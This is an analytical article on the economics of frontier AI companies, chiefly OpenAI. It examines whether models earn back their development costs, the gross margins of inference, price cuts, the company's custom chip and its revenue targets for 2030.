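A company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it needs at almost no cost, so additional users require more inference but no more training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each user. Growing from 10 million to 100 million users would cut the development cost per user from $100 to $10, but raise the total annual inference bill from $100 million to $1 billion.

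Growth in users can make research affordable if the research budget grows more slowly than the number of users. Under OpenAI's plan for 2026 to 2030, the two grow at about the same rate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had 910 million weekly users in early 2026 and was aiming for 2.75 billion by 2030. Research compute comes to about $35 per weekly user in 2026 and about $36 in 2030. OpenAI expects research to take a smaller share of its revenue by then because it plans to earn about $100 per weekly user, up from $33.

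## Whether a model earns back its development cost

The cost of developing a model does not rise with the number of users, so a model with enough paying customers can earn it back. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that models already do this, and that their companies lose money only because they are by then developing more expensive successors.

### The argument from Altman and Amodei

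Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner in August 2025, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He added that OpenAI would always be training its next model, but could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it needed to. In December 2025 he said he expected the losses to end as revenue grew and inference became a larger part of OpenAI's computing, until it "subsumes the training expense", as Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* quotes him. He said OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if its training costs were growing less.

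Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated the argument with numbers in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his simplified example, a company trains one model a year. Each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before and brings in twice its training cost the following year.

| $ million | Cost of training this year's model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's result for the year | Eventual profit on this year's model |
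|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 200 | −800 | +1,000 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 | +10,000 |

Amodei's example stops at 2025. If the third model also earned twice its cost, and the company spent another $10 billion on training in 2026 instead of $100 billion, it would make a profit of $10 billion that year. He expects something like this to happen once models can't get any larger.

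In this example, the company's overall profit also depends heavily on the latest model. The third model costs $10 billion, about nine times the combined profit from the first two. If it brought in only $5 billion, the company would have lost $3.9 billion on all three, even though the first two were profitable. Amodei himself raised this possibility.

He also assumed that inference cost too little to change the result. At OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2025, 33%, the first model's $200 million in revenue would leave $66 million after inference, less than the $100 million it cost to train. Revenue of twice the training cost yields a profit only if the gross margin is above 50%. In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes inference. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and it brings in $4 billion, while the company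 spends $10 billion on the next one. "Each model makes money, but the company loses money," he said. The gross margin in this version is 75%, more than twice OpenAI's.

Amodei described to Patel what a company's finances would look like once training budgets level off. The company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on training and half on inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves $50 billion before salaries and other costs. Revenue covers the whole computing bill when the gross margin is higher than the share of computing spending that goes to research. In his example, the margin is 67% and the research share is 50%. OpenAI's research share in 2025 was also about half, but its margin was only a third. Under the early-2026 forecast, research takes about two-thirds of computing costs through 2030, so the average gross margin would have to exceed two-thirds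 for revenue to cover computing alone.

### The case of GPT-5

For a single model, the argument comes down to one condition:

Monthly gross profit × months in service > development cost

In January 2026, Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View published a study of whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost. Epoch AI revised the figures in March, raising its estimate for inference and lowering the one for marketing.

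Outsiders have financial figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so Epoch treated everything the company sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December as a single product. It estimated revenue from two reported figures, a little over $1 billion for July and about $1.7 billion a month at the end of the year. It used the reported gross margin for 2025 to calculate that inference cost about $8.8 billion that year, then assigned these four months a share of that cost equal to their share of the year's revenue.

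| August–December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference, including free users | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff outside research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Operating result before research | about 0 |

The gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. The operating margin before research is about −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. Neither figure subtracts the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which would probably turn the operating result into a clear loss.

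Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including salaries and data. OpenAI spent about 35% of that, or $5 billion, between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. At a gross profit of $500 million a month, GPT-5 needed ten months in service to earn back the $5 billion. It was in service for four months and earned back about 40%. The uncertainty in Epoch's gross margin estimate alone puts the payback time between about seven and thirteen months. If staff and marketing costs are also counted, almost nothing was left over each month, so GPT-5 would not have earned back the $5 billion even with more time in service.

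The audited accounts, which became public three months after the revision, show a higher gross margin (43%) but also higher research and development costs ($19.18 billion). Applying Epoch's method to them gives a gross profit of about $2.6 billion and a development cost of $6.7 billion, so the payback time is still about ten months.

Keeping the same family of models in service for longer didn't close the gap. Epoch extended the calculation to the end of February 2026, when GPT-5.2 was still the default model. Gross profit since August had reached about $4 billion, but the development cost had risen to more than $7 billion, because GPT-5.2 probably took at least two more months of research. At February's gross profit of $700 million a month, OpenAI would have needed more than four months to earn the remaining $3 billion. It released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, according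 to Epoch AI's list of models.

Epoch discloses that it has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that none of them reviewed or endorsed the analysis. Its finding contradicts what the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have said, so there is little sign that these relationships made the analysis more favorable to the two companies.

A more serious weakness is the $5 billion estimate of GPT-5's development cost. Epoch acknowledges that there is no clear way to decide which research belongs to GPT-5. Earlier reasoning models such as o1 helped produce it, which would make the true cost higher, but some of the work done between April and August will also help later models, which would lower it.

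Comparing whole years avoids most of this problem. In Amodei's example, a company earns back one year's research spending in the next. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, and its gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, or 71% of that. If fourth-quarter revenue reaches $12.5 billion in 2026 and the gross margin stays at 43%, the year's gross profit would be about $15 billion, or 78% of 2025's research and development costs. By this measure OpenAI comes closer to earning back its research spending than GPT-5 did but still falls short, even before counting marketing and administration.

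### Whether research is a running cost

Critics of the per-model view object that a cost that recurs with every release is part of running the business. *AI labs are running the burn-now-dominate-later playbook* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Zaruko on the Journal's figures, compares profit that excludes training costs to an oil company's profit that excludes drilling costs.

In defense of AI companies, the newsletter Understanding AI compares them to a chain of stores whose older branches make money while the new ones lose it. In the first month of its third year, the chain earns $7,500 from three established stores and loses $22,000 on four new ones, so its total loss is the largest yet even though the business is sound. But an established store can keep its customers when the chain opens another one across town, whereas a new model takes over the customers of the old one. Amodei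 compared his business to drug development, in which one successful drug pays for work on ten more. *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?*, from the venture capital firm Foundamental, replies that drug companies have patents to protect their income, while AI companies have neither patents nor customers who find it hard to leave.

The best reply to the critics is that much of the research is useful for more than one model. Methods, data and partly trained models carry over, so charging all of the research to the next release overstates what that release cost. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how long a model's share of revenue and its company's lead in capability last, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A leading model lost about 96% of its share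 of revenue within a year. The lead in capability that a company gained from a release shrank much more slowly, by roughly 40% to 50% a year.

Zhang and colleagues then applied these rates to OpenAI's research computing in 2025, which they put at $8.3 billion. They subtracted the year's loss of value from what OpenAI had left after paying for inference. They estimated its revenue at about $11.6 billion, but the audited figure was $13.07 billion, so the last column shows the same calculation with the audited figure.

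| Share of research computing useful for one model only | Value lost in 2025, $ billion | Left over, study's revenue | Left over, audited revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| Half | 5.3 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| One-tenth | 4.2 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

With the audited revenue, OpenAI roughly breaks even if half of the research carries over, and has a small surplus if nine-tenths does. These results exclude all salaries, and Epoch estimates the pay of research staff alone at $4.6 billion. Counting the research that carries over therefore makes the loss much smaller but does not turn it into a profit.

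Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a model's cost. Zhang and colleagues compared the lifetime revenue of ten models with the estimated cost of their final training runs. At a gross margin of 60%, the typical model earned back the cost of its final run 2.6 times over, although the results ranged from a tenth of the cost to 28 times, and most of the cost estimates are uncertain. At OpenAI's margin of 33%, the typical figure would be about 1.4, which is still a profit. But OpenAI's research computing in 2025 cost more than ten times as much as the final runs of the models it released that year. Altman and Amodei are probably right if a model's cost means only its final training run, but the evidence is against them, at least for OpenAI, if it also includes the experiments that made the run possible.

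### How long a model stays competitive

A longer time in service would help a model earn back its development cost, but models now hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to mid-2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

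The differences between the leaders are also small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites scores from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481, a gap at which voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. Models that anyone can download and run were an average of four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore soon be competing with nearly free products.

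Losing the lead costs a company money only if its customers leave, and how fast they leave depends on who they are. On OpenRouter, a leading model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of what it lost. The share halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation. A buyer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, so these rates are probably near the upper limit for business customers.

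Large companies seldom drop an AI provider. Only 11% of teams changed providers in a year, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), but over about the same period the share of companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models. A company set up this way can shift most of its work to a rival provider without ending a contract, and statistics on provider changes would not show it.

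Consumers use several services too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users and found that they used 2.8 chat services on average and that only 17.6% used just one. The sample is small, and using a second service doesn't mean canceling the first. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that chat histories, and the personalization that services build from them, give people a reason to stay. According to the same paper, a large price difference can outweigh that reason, as when the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek.

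Consumers provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, and when OpenAI replaces a model in ChatGPT, subscribers usually move to the new one automatically. So when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 after four months, GPT-5's customers moved to it rather than to a competitor. This is a reason to judge OpenAI by its whole series of models, but it also means OpenAI has to keep paying to develop new ones.

### What would happen if OpenAI cut back

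At its most extreme, the cut that OpenAI says it could make would end all spending on research computing. At the planned $32 billion for 2026, this would save about $8 billion a quarter and would have reduced the third-quarter adjusted operating loss from $10.9 billion to $2.9 billion. To break even, OpenAI would also have to cut other costs, such as researchers' pay, unless research computing has cost nearly $3 billion a quarter more than planned.

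A company that stopped training new models would start to lose revenue as rivals' models improved. Patel suggested to Amodei that its profits would last two months, and Amodei said that it would lose demand.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on OpenRouter, a large developer that released nothing new while its rivals kept improving would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If the market tripled in that time, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's sales have grown, the developer's revenue would still fall by about 60%.

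Such a fall would reduce OpenAI's quarterly revenue from $10 billion to about $3.8 billion. If inference costs fell in line with sales, keeping the gross margin at 33%, and other costs stayed the same, the quarterly loss would grow from $2.9 billion to about $5 billion. That is less than half of the actual loss, because OpenAI currently spends more on research computing than it earns in gross profit. Stopping research would save money for at least a year, but the company would be shrinking and still losing money. OpenAI's sales would probably fall more slowly than this, because it has many loyal consumers.

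Altman made a milder claim in December 2025, that OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if its training costs grew less. The early-2026 forecast supports this if spending less on training would not reduce revenue. If OpenAI kept research computing at $32 billion a year and everything else went as planned, its cash flow would still be about −$24 billion in 2027, but it would turn positive in 2028, at +$4 billion, two years earlier than forecast. OpenAI would not necessarily fall far behind, since Anthropic reportedly plans to spend about $32 billion on training in 2028.

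However, at a gross margin of 33%, losing $12 billion of revenue, about a tenth of the sales OpenAI expects in 2028, would eliminate the surplus. At a higher margin, a smaller shortfall would be enough.

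## The cost of serving users

The amount OpenAI can afford to spend on research depends on how much revenue is left after it pays to serve its users. In 2025, it had 33 cents of each dollar left by the measure in its investor documents and 43 cents by its audited accounts.

### What drives the cost of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token requires a calculation that runs through the model, and a larger model generally needs more arithmetic for it. The cost of an answer is roughly:

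Cost = number of tokens × price of a chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. Each million tokens then costs about 56 cents. If the chip sits idle half the time, that cost doubles to $1.11. If the company also has to pay $3 an hour because it needs the chip urgently, the cost rises to $1.67.

A model can process far more tokens than appear in its answer. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees. Agents, which carry out whole tasks using software tools, call the model again after each step and can run for hours. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a task that takes 30 requests. Each request repeats the instructions and everything that has happened so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the thirtieth request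 contains 30,000, and the 30 requests together contain 465,000.

Companies store the calculations for text the model has already read so they don't have to repeat them, which is called caching. They charge much less for cached text, but agents use so much of it that it makes up most of the bill. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cached text at 96% to 99% of the token costs of coding agents.

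### The fall in gross margin in 2025

OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder, partly because demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Revenue grew only 3.5-fold, so the adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. OpenAI had aimed for 46%, and on revenue of $13.07 billion the 13-point shortfall cost it about $1.7 billion. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic projected a margin of about 40% in December 2025, which is not much better.

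For later years, OpenAI forecasts margins of 52% to 67%, below its earlier goal of 70% by 2029. It seems to have expected most of the improvement in 2026. The research firm Sacra puts projected inference costs at $14.1 billion for that year, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. With the $30 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2026, the margin would be 53%, 20 points higher than the year before.

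### Why the audited margin is higher

The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, less than the roughly $8.8 billion in inference costs that the adjusted margin implies. Cost of revenue should be the larger figure, since it normally also includes items such as customer support. OpenAI therefore probably records at least $1.3 billion of inference under another heading.

The usual suggestion is that OpenAI counts some of the cost of serving free users as marketing. The Hacker News commenter bfirsh, who runs an inference company, says this is common practice because free use is a way to acquire customers. Marketing is an operating expense, so moving the cost there raises the gross margin without changing the operating loss.

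Epoch AI reached the same explanation from a discrepancy in press reports. One report put OpenAI's 2024 sales and marketing costs at $300 million, while a later one implied more than $1 billion. The audited accounts support the higher figure, showing $1.11 billion in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025. If the $300 million was ordinary marketing and grew in line with revenue, it would have reached about $1 billion in 2025. The remaining $4.7 billion would be enough to cover all the inference for free users, which cost about $4 billion.

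Microsoft's bills suggest that not all free use was counted as marketing. According to Zitron, only $527 million of what Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025 fell under sales and marketing. If all free use counted as marketing, other suppliers would have had to provide about $3.5 billion of it, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier that year.

How much inference spending is missing from OpenAI's cost of revenue depends on where the company records the revenue share it pays Microsoft. Epoch AI puts the rate at about 20%, which neither company has confirmed, and says the payment would usually belong in cost of revenue. At that rate, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $2.6 billion for 2025. If cost of revenue includes that payment, the remaining $4.9 billion is close to the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on inference for paying users, so nearly all inference for free users would have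 to be recorded elsewhere. If cost of revenue doesn't include the payment, only about $1.3 billion of inference is missing from it.

The audited gross margin therefore very likely excludes some of the cost of serving free users, but the amount could be anywhere from $1.3 billion to almost $4 billion. This cost is most plausibly recorded as marketing. Another commenter in the same discussion had also seen companies record part of it as research when free users provide useful data.

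The choice of costs changes the margin for 2025 a great deal:

| Costs counted | $ billion | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users only | 4.5 | 66% |
| Audited cost of revenue | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference | 8.8 | 33% |
| All inference and a 20% revenue share | 11.4 | 13% |

Paying customers therefore comfortably covered the cost of their own use. The 33% figure better reflects the business as a whole, because OpenAI has to pay for free users' inference no matter where it records the cost.

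### Why OpenAI serves free users

Epoch AI estimates that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference in 2025. A cost of $4 billion, spread over the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT each week without paying, is about $5 per person per year. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook, gives a lower total of $2.9 billion. That figure is doubtful because it doesn't appear in the article the note cites for it, and the note's 910 million "nonpaying users" are all of ChatGPT's weekly users, including those who pay.

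OpenAI says it offers free access partly because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It also has a commercial argument. When it announced its own chip, OpenAI (2026) described a cycle in which better products bring more usage, more customers and more revenue to reinvest in infrastructure. Free users may later subscribe, and OpenAI can show them advertisements in the meantime.

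Serving free users is a fairly inexpensive way to find subscribers. ChatGPT has about 17 free users for each subscriber, and at $5 each they cost about $85 a year, while a standard Plus subscription brings in $240. But heavier use by free users, for instance of agents, would raise the cost without adding subscription revenue. OpenAI already lets free users run one of its mid-priced models in Codex.

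### PitchBook's break-even estimate

Rolfes calculated in June 2026 that OpenAI needs a gross margin of about 54% to break even at $30 billion of revenue, or 42% at $100 billion. These numbers come from an analyst's model, not from OpenAI. The values marked on his chart all fit one formula:

Cash flow = (gross margin − 37%) × revenue − $5 billion

At $30 billion of revenue, the fixed $5 billion is about 17% of sales, so the required margin is 37% + 17% = 54%. At $100 billion, it is 5% of sales, and the required margin is 42%. If the margin is below 37%, additional sales increase the loss. At a 33% margin, OpenAI would burn $6.2 billion on revenue of $30 billion and $9 billion on revenue of $100 billion.

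The 37% matches the sum of three costs that Rolfes estimates for the first quarter of 2026: research and development at 20% of revenue, sales and administration at 12%, and payments to Microsoft at 5%. The research figure is far too low to include research compute, since OpenAI's research and development costs were 147% of revenue in 2025. Rolfes puts most of the difference in a remainder called "infrastructure/other". This remainder is $6.7 billion, nearly the whole adjusted loss for the quarter, but the break-even formula leaves it out. The formula therefore gives a cash burn of $6.2 billion for 2026 at the current margin, compared with the $25 billion OpenAI had forecast.

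His estimate is therefore closer to a break-even point before research compute. Read that way, it agrees well with OpenAI's forecast for 2026, which included a margin of about 53% and a small profit before research compute.

OpenAI plans to spend about 36% of its 2030 revenue on research compute, which raises the margin it needs to break even. If that 36% replaces the 20% in Rolfes's model, the break-even margin is about 55%, but this leaves nothing for researchers' pay. If it is added to the 20%, the break-even margin is about 75%. OpenAI's forecast margin range of 52% to 67% includes 55% but not 75%.

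The payments to Microsoft are another weak point. Rolfes uses 5% because a cap limits OpenAI's total payments through 2030. At the full 20% rate, the break-even margins would be 69% and 57%. He also had no gross margin for 2026, so he applied the 2025 figure to the first quarter.

Rolfes estimates that each paying user costs $78 to $89 a month to serve, but he appears to have divided all of OpenAI's adjusted costs, including research, by the number of subscribers. Inference for paying users cost $4.5 billion in 2025. That would have been $12.50 a month per subscriber even if OpenAI had averaged only 30 million subscribers that year and spent none of the money on business customers.

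### Cheaper tokens and heavier use

OpenAI cut its prices for software developers several times in the second half of 2026. The table compares the prices of its three main model lines in June with those of their successors in October. The prices come from Woolf, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) and 吕's *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (2026).

| $ per million tokens | Input, June | Input, October | Output, June | Output, October |
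|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (smallest) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 0.50 |
| Terra | 2.50 | 1.00 | 15.00 | 5.00 |
| Sol | 5.00 | 2.00 | 30.00 | 10.00 |

OpenAI attributes the cuts to efficiency. It used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level software that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also improved a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once, which produced over 15% more tokens from the same amount of computing. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports a similar explanation for the September cuts.

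Together, the two gains that OpenAI quantified would lower costs by about 30%, but on 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80%. If costs fell by just 30%, the new price would cover inference only if Luna's margin had been above 71% before the cut. The savings may have been larger, because OpenAI says that better distribution of work among its chips also "dramatically" reduced costs, though it gives no number.

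Competition probably explains part of the cuts. In mid-July, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. Woolf notes that without the July cut, Luna would have compared poorly with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost per task.

Customers' total spending rose between April and October even as the average cost per token fell to 43.3% of its April level, according to data Woolf cites from Vercel, whose service connects developers to many AI models. Usage must therefore have grown more than 2.3-fold. Customers paid these prices to several AI companies, so the data is weak evidence of OpenAI's own costs.

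If OpenAI's prices fall by half, its cost per token must also fall by half to keep the margin at 33%, and by about 65% to raise it to 53%. The pressure to cut costs is weaker in ChatGPT, where OpenAI left subscription prices unchanged in July. But it also made Luna and Terra count for less against usage limits, so subscribers can use more for the same fee.

It is hard to tell from the reported quarterly results whether the gross margin has improved, because an operating margin such as the −109% that Dina gives for the third quarter is compatible with a wide range of gross margins. On that quarter's revenue of $10 billion, raising the gross margin from 33% to 53% would save $2 billion, less than a fifth of the adjusted operating loss.

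### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI has designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with the semiconductor company Broadcom. It announced the chip in June 2026 and plans to begin using it by the end of the year. Large volumes will come only in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and OpenAI aims to have 10 gigawatts of its own chips by 2029, a third of the 30 gigawatts it plans to have in 2030. Not all the early chips will add to OpenAI's own capacity immediately or on its own terms, because Broadcom reportedly demanded a guarantee that Microsoft would buy 40% of them to secure the first phase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

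In OpenAI's tests, its Jalapeño chip processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on certain inference tasks, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency* (Hart, 2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) ran their own benchmark at OpenAI's invitation and reported in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

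OpenAI hasn't said how much money the Jalapeño chip will save. Lower electricity bills alone would make little difference. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one gigawatt for a year costs about $0.7 billion, or 5% of the roughly $13.6 billion that OpenAI paid per gigawatt of computing in 2025. The larger benefit would be more output from each gigawatt. If a gigawatt of Jalapeño chips cost as much as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips and handled all of OpenAI's inference at the tested efficiency, the 2025 gross margin would have been 55% to 65% instead of 33%.

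That calculation is optimistic because the chip will handle only part of the work at first and OpenAI may use the savings to lower prices. Rolfes, who calls the Broadcom chip Titan, expects no savings before 2027 and a margin of 45% in his favorable case.

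## The revenue OpenAI needs by 2030

Cheaper inference would let OpenAI keep more of each dollar it earns, but the forecast depends even more on total revenue. The Decoder lists four sources of 2030 revenue in the early-2026 forecast.

| Source | 2030, $ billion | Share of total | Starting point, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 150 | 53% | not reported |
| Business subscriptions | 70 | 25% | 2 in 2025 |
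| Developers | 47.5 | 17% | not reported |
| Devices and new products | 15 | 5% | 0.1 in 2026 (forecast) |
| Total | 282.5 | 100% | 13.1 in 2025 |

The total fits the figures that Ghaffary and Fast Company reported.

Device revenue is the most speculative part of the forecast because OpenAI doesn't sell any devices yet. The company is developing several, including a smart speaker, and could ship the first in spring 2027. The forecast has device revenue growing from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $15 billion in 2030. That is only about 5% of forecast 2030 sales, so the forecast depends mainly on consumers and businesses.

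### The growth this requires

OpenAI raised its revenue forecast in July 2026. According to Milwaukee Sun, it then expected $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. That is a 9.7-fold increase in four years, or about 77% a year:

(350 ÷ 36)^(1/4) ≈ 1.77

The chipmaker Nvidia is one of the few companies that have grown this fast from such a large base. Its annual results show that revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $216 billion in the one that ended in January 2026, an average increase of about 100% a year. Nvidia funded its growth from the large profit it made on its chips, while OpenAI has to raise money to grow.

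Anthropic has also grown faster than OpenAI needs to, although only for a short time. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and another 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to Dina. That was about 3.6 times its first-quarter revenue. These two cases show that a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales can grow 77% a year. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI can sustain that rate until 2030, when it would have to add well over $100 billion of sales in a single year.

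OpenAI expects the fastest growth to come early. Its July forecast totals $840 billion of revenue over the five years, more than the roughly $760 billion that steady growth of 77% a year would produce. By December the company expected revenue to triple in 2027, from about $35 billion to $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Revenue would then need to grow about 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030.

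This makes 2027 the most demanding year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or roughly $4.2 billion a month. At a steady growth rate, monthly revenue would have to rise by about 11% every month to total $105 billion in 2027. It would reach about $14.6 billion in December 2027, 3.5 times the November 2026 level. Growth of 11% a month is about 37% a quarter. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, when it rose by 49%, but not in the second, when it rose by 18%.

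Outsiders have underestimated OpenAI's sales before. In June 2026, Rolfes wrote that the company could reach its target of about $30 billion for the year only if sales sped up in the second half, and that no data yet supported such a change. Sales then sped up, and if the fourth quarter matches the current annualized pace, they will total about $35 billion for the year.

### Users and subscriptions

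OpenAI aims to have 2.75 billion people using ChatGPT every week by 2030. It missed an earlier target of a billion by the end of 2025 and had only 910 million early the next year. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 allegedly caused the slowdown. Altman then wrote in an internal memo that ChatGPT was again growing by 10% a month. At that rate, it would have had about 1.6 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, gives the number as "more than 1 billion".

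To grow from 1 billion users to 2.75 billion by the end of 2030, ChatGPT needs about 26% more users each year. It gained at least 10% in the roughly six months before the August announcement, which is about 21% a year. The required rate is not far above the recent one, but growth usually gets harder as fewer people are left who haven't tried a service.

To reach $150 billion, OpenAI needs 2.75 times as many weekly users and a little over twice as much revenue from each. Consumers brought in about half of its revenue at the end of September, or some $25 billion a year at the current pace. That is about $25 per weekly user, including those who pay nothing. The forecast for 2030 works out to about $55 per user.

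Subscriptions could supply all of this only if many more users paid. At $240 a year, the price of the standard Plus plan, OpenAI would need 625 million subscribers to bring in $150 billion. That is 23% of the weekly users it hopes to have, whereas about 6% of weekly users subscribed in early 2026. OpenAI would need even more subscribers if some chose cheaper plans.

According to Rolfes, 41% of subscribers cancel within a year, so OpenAI would also have to replace about 256 million a year to stay at 625 million.

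OpenAI doesn't appear to be counting on subscriptions for most of the increase. Rolfes reports that the company projects $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030. The four sources in the early-2026 forecast already account for the whole total, so advertising, a business OpenAI started in February 2026, probably falls under consumers, where it would make up two-thirds of the $150 billion. Subscriptions would then have to bring in only $50 billion, which would take about 208 million Plus subscribers, or 7.6% of the expected users. That is not much more than the present share.

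### Business customers

Business subscriptions and sales to developers together make up $117.5 billion of the 2030 forecast, or 42%. Businesses already account for a larger share than that. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said most of the company's revenue now came from enterprise sales, according to Landymore.

If business sales are running at about $25 billion a year, they need to grow 4.7-fold by 2030, or about 47% a year. Consumer revenue needs to grow sixfold from the same level, or about 57% a year. Business sales are closer to their target and have recently grown faster. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). None of the reports on the July forecast breaks down the $350 billion, so OpenAI may since have changed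 the split it expects between business and consumer revenue.

OpenAI achieved this growth partly by cutting prices to win business customers, according to 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. If the price per token falls by half, customers have to use twice as many tokens to keep revenue the same, and four times as many to double it.

OpenAI also began the year in a weak position among large companies. Rolfes, using data from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that its share of business spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. The 2026 shares are approximate because they are interpolated, and they predate the models and price cuts that helped OpenAI's sales in the summer. He argues that companies usually adopt AI programming tools first, then buy more from the same provider. He estimates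 that Anthropic's Claude Code had about 54% of the business market for such tools.

A smaller share of a growing market can still bring in more money. If OpenAI kept 27%, businesses would have to spend about $435 billion on language models in 2030 for OpenAI to reach $117.5 billion. With half the market, as before, $235 billion would be enough.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. It forecast advertising revenue of $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. So far it has published only annualized figures, which make its advertising revenue look closer to the forecast than it is.

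| Date in 2026 | Annualized advertising revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Late March | 0.1 |
| End of August | 1 |
| Before the holiday shopping season | 2 |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | 3 |

OpenAI itself gave the August figure, saying it had reached $1 billion in less than 200 days and had tens of thousands of advertisers. Friar gave the two later figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

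The $3 billion figure is weak evidence of lasting growth. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, and brands compete for advertising space around it. Annualizing sales from such a day assumes the whole year is equally busy. At $2 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $5.5 million a day from ads, compared with about $8.2 million at $3 billion. A single day at the higher rate would add $1 billion to the annualized figure but only $2.7 million to actual revenue. EconoTimes doesn't say exactly which period Friar used, and advertising sales in January would be a better test.

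Even if the higher pace lasts through December, ads will bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026, a little over a third of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI forecast. This estimate assumes that revenue rose steadily between the reported dates. *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) estimated about $0.5 billion for the first full year, but it was written in early September, before the autumn increase.

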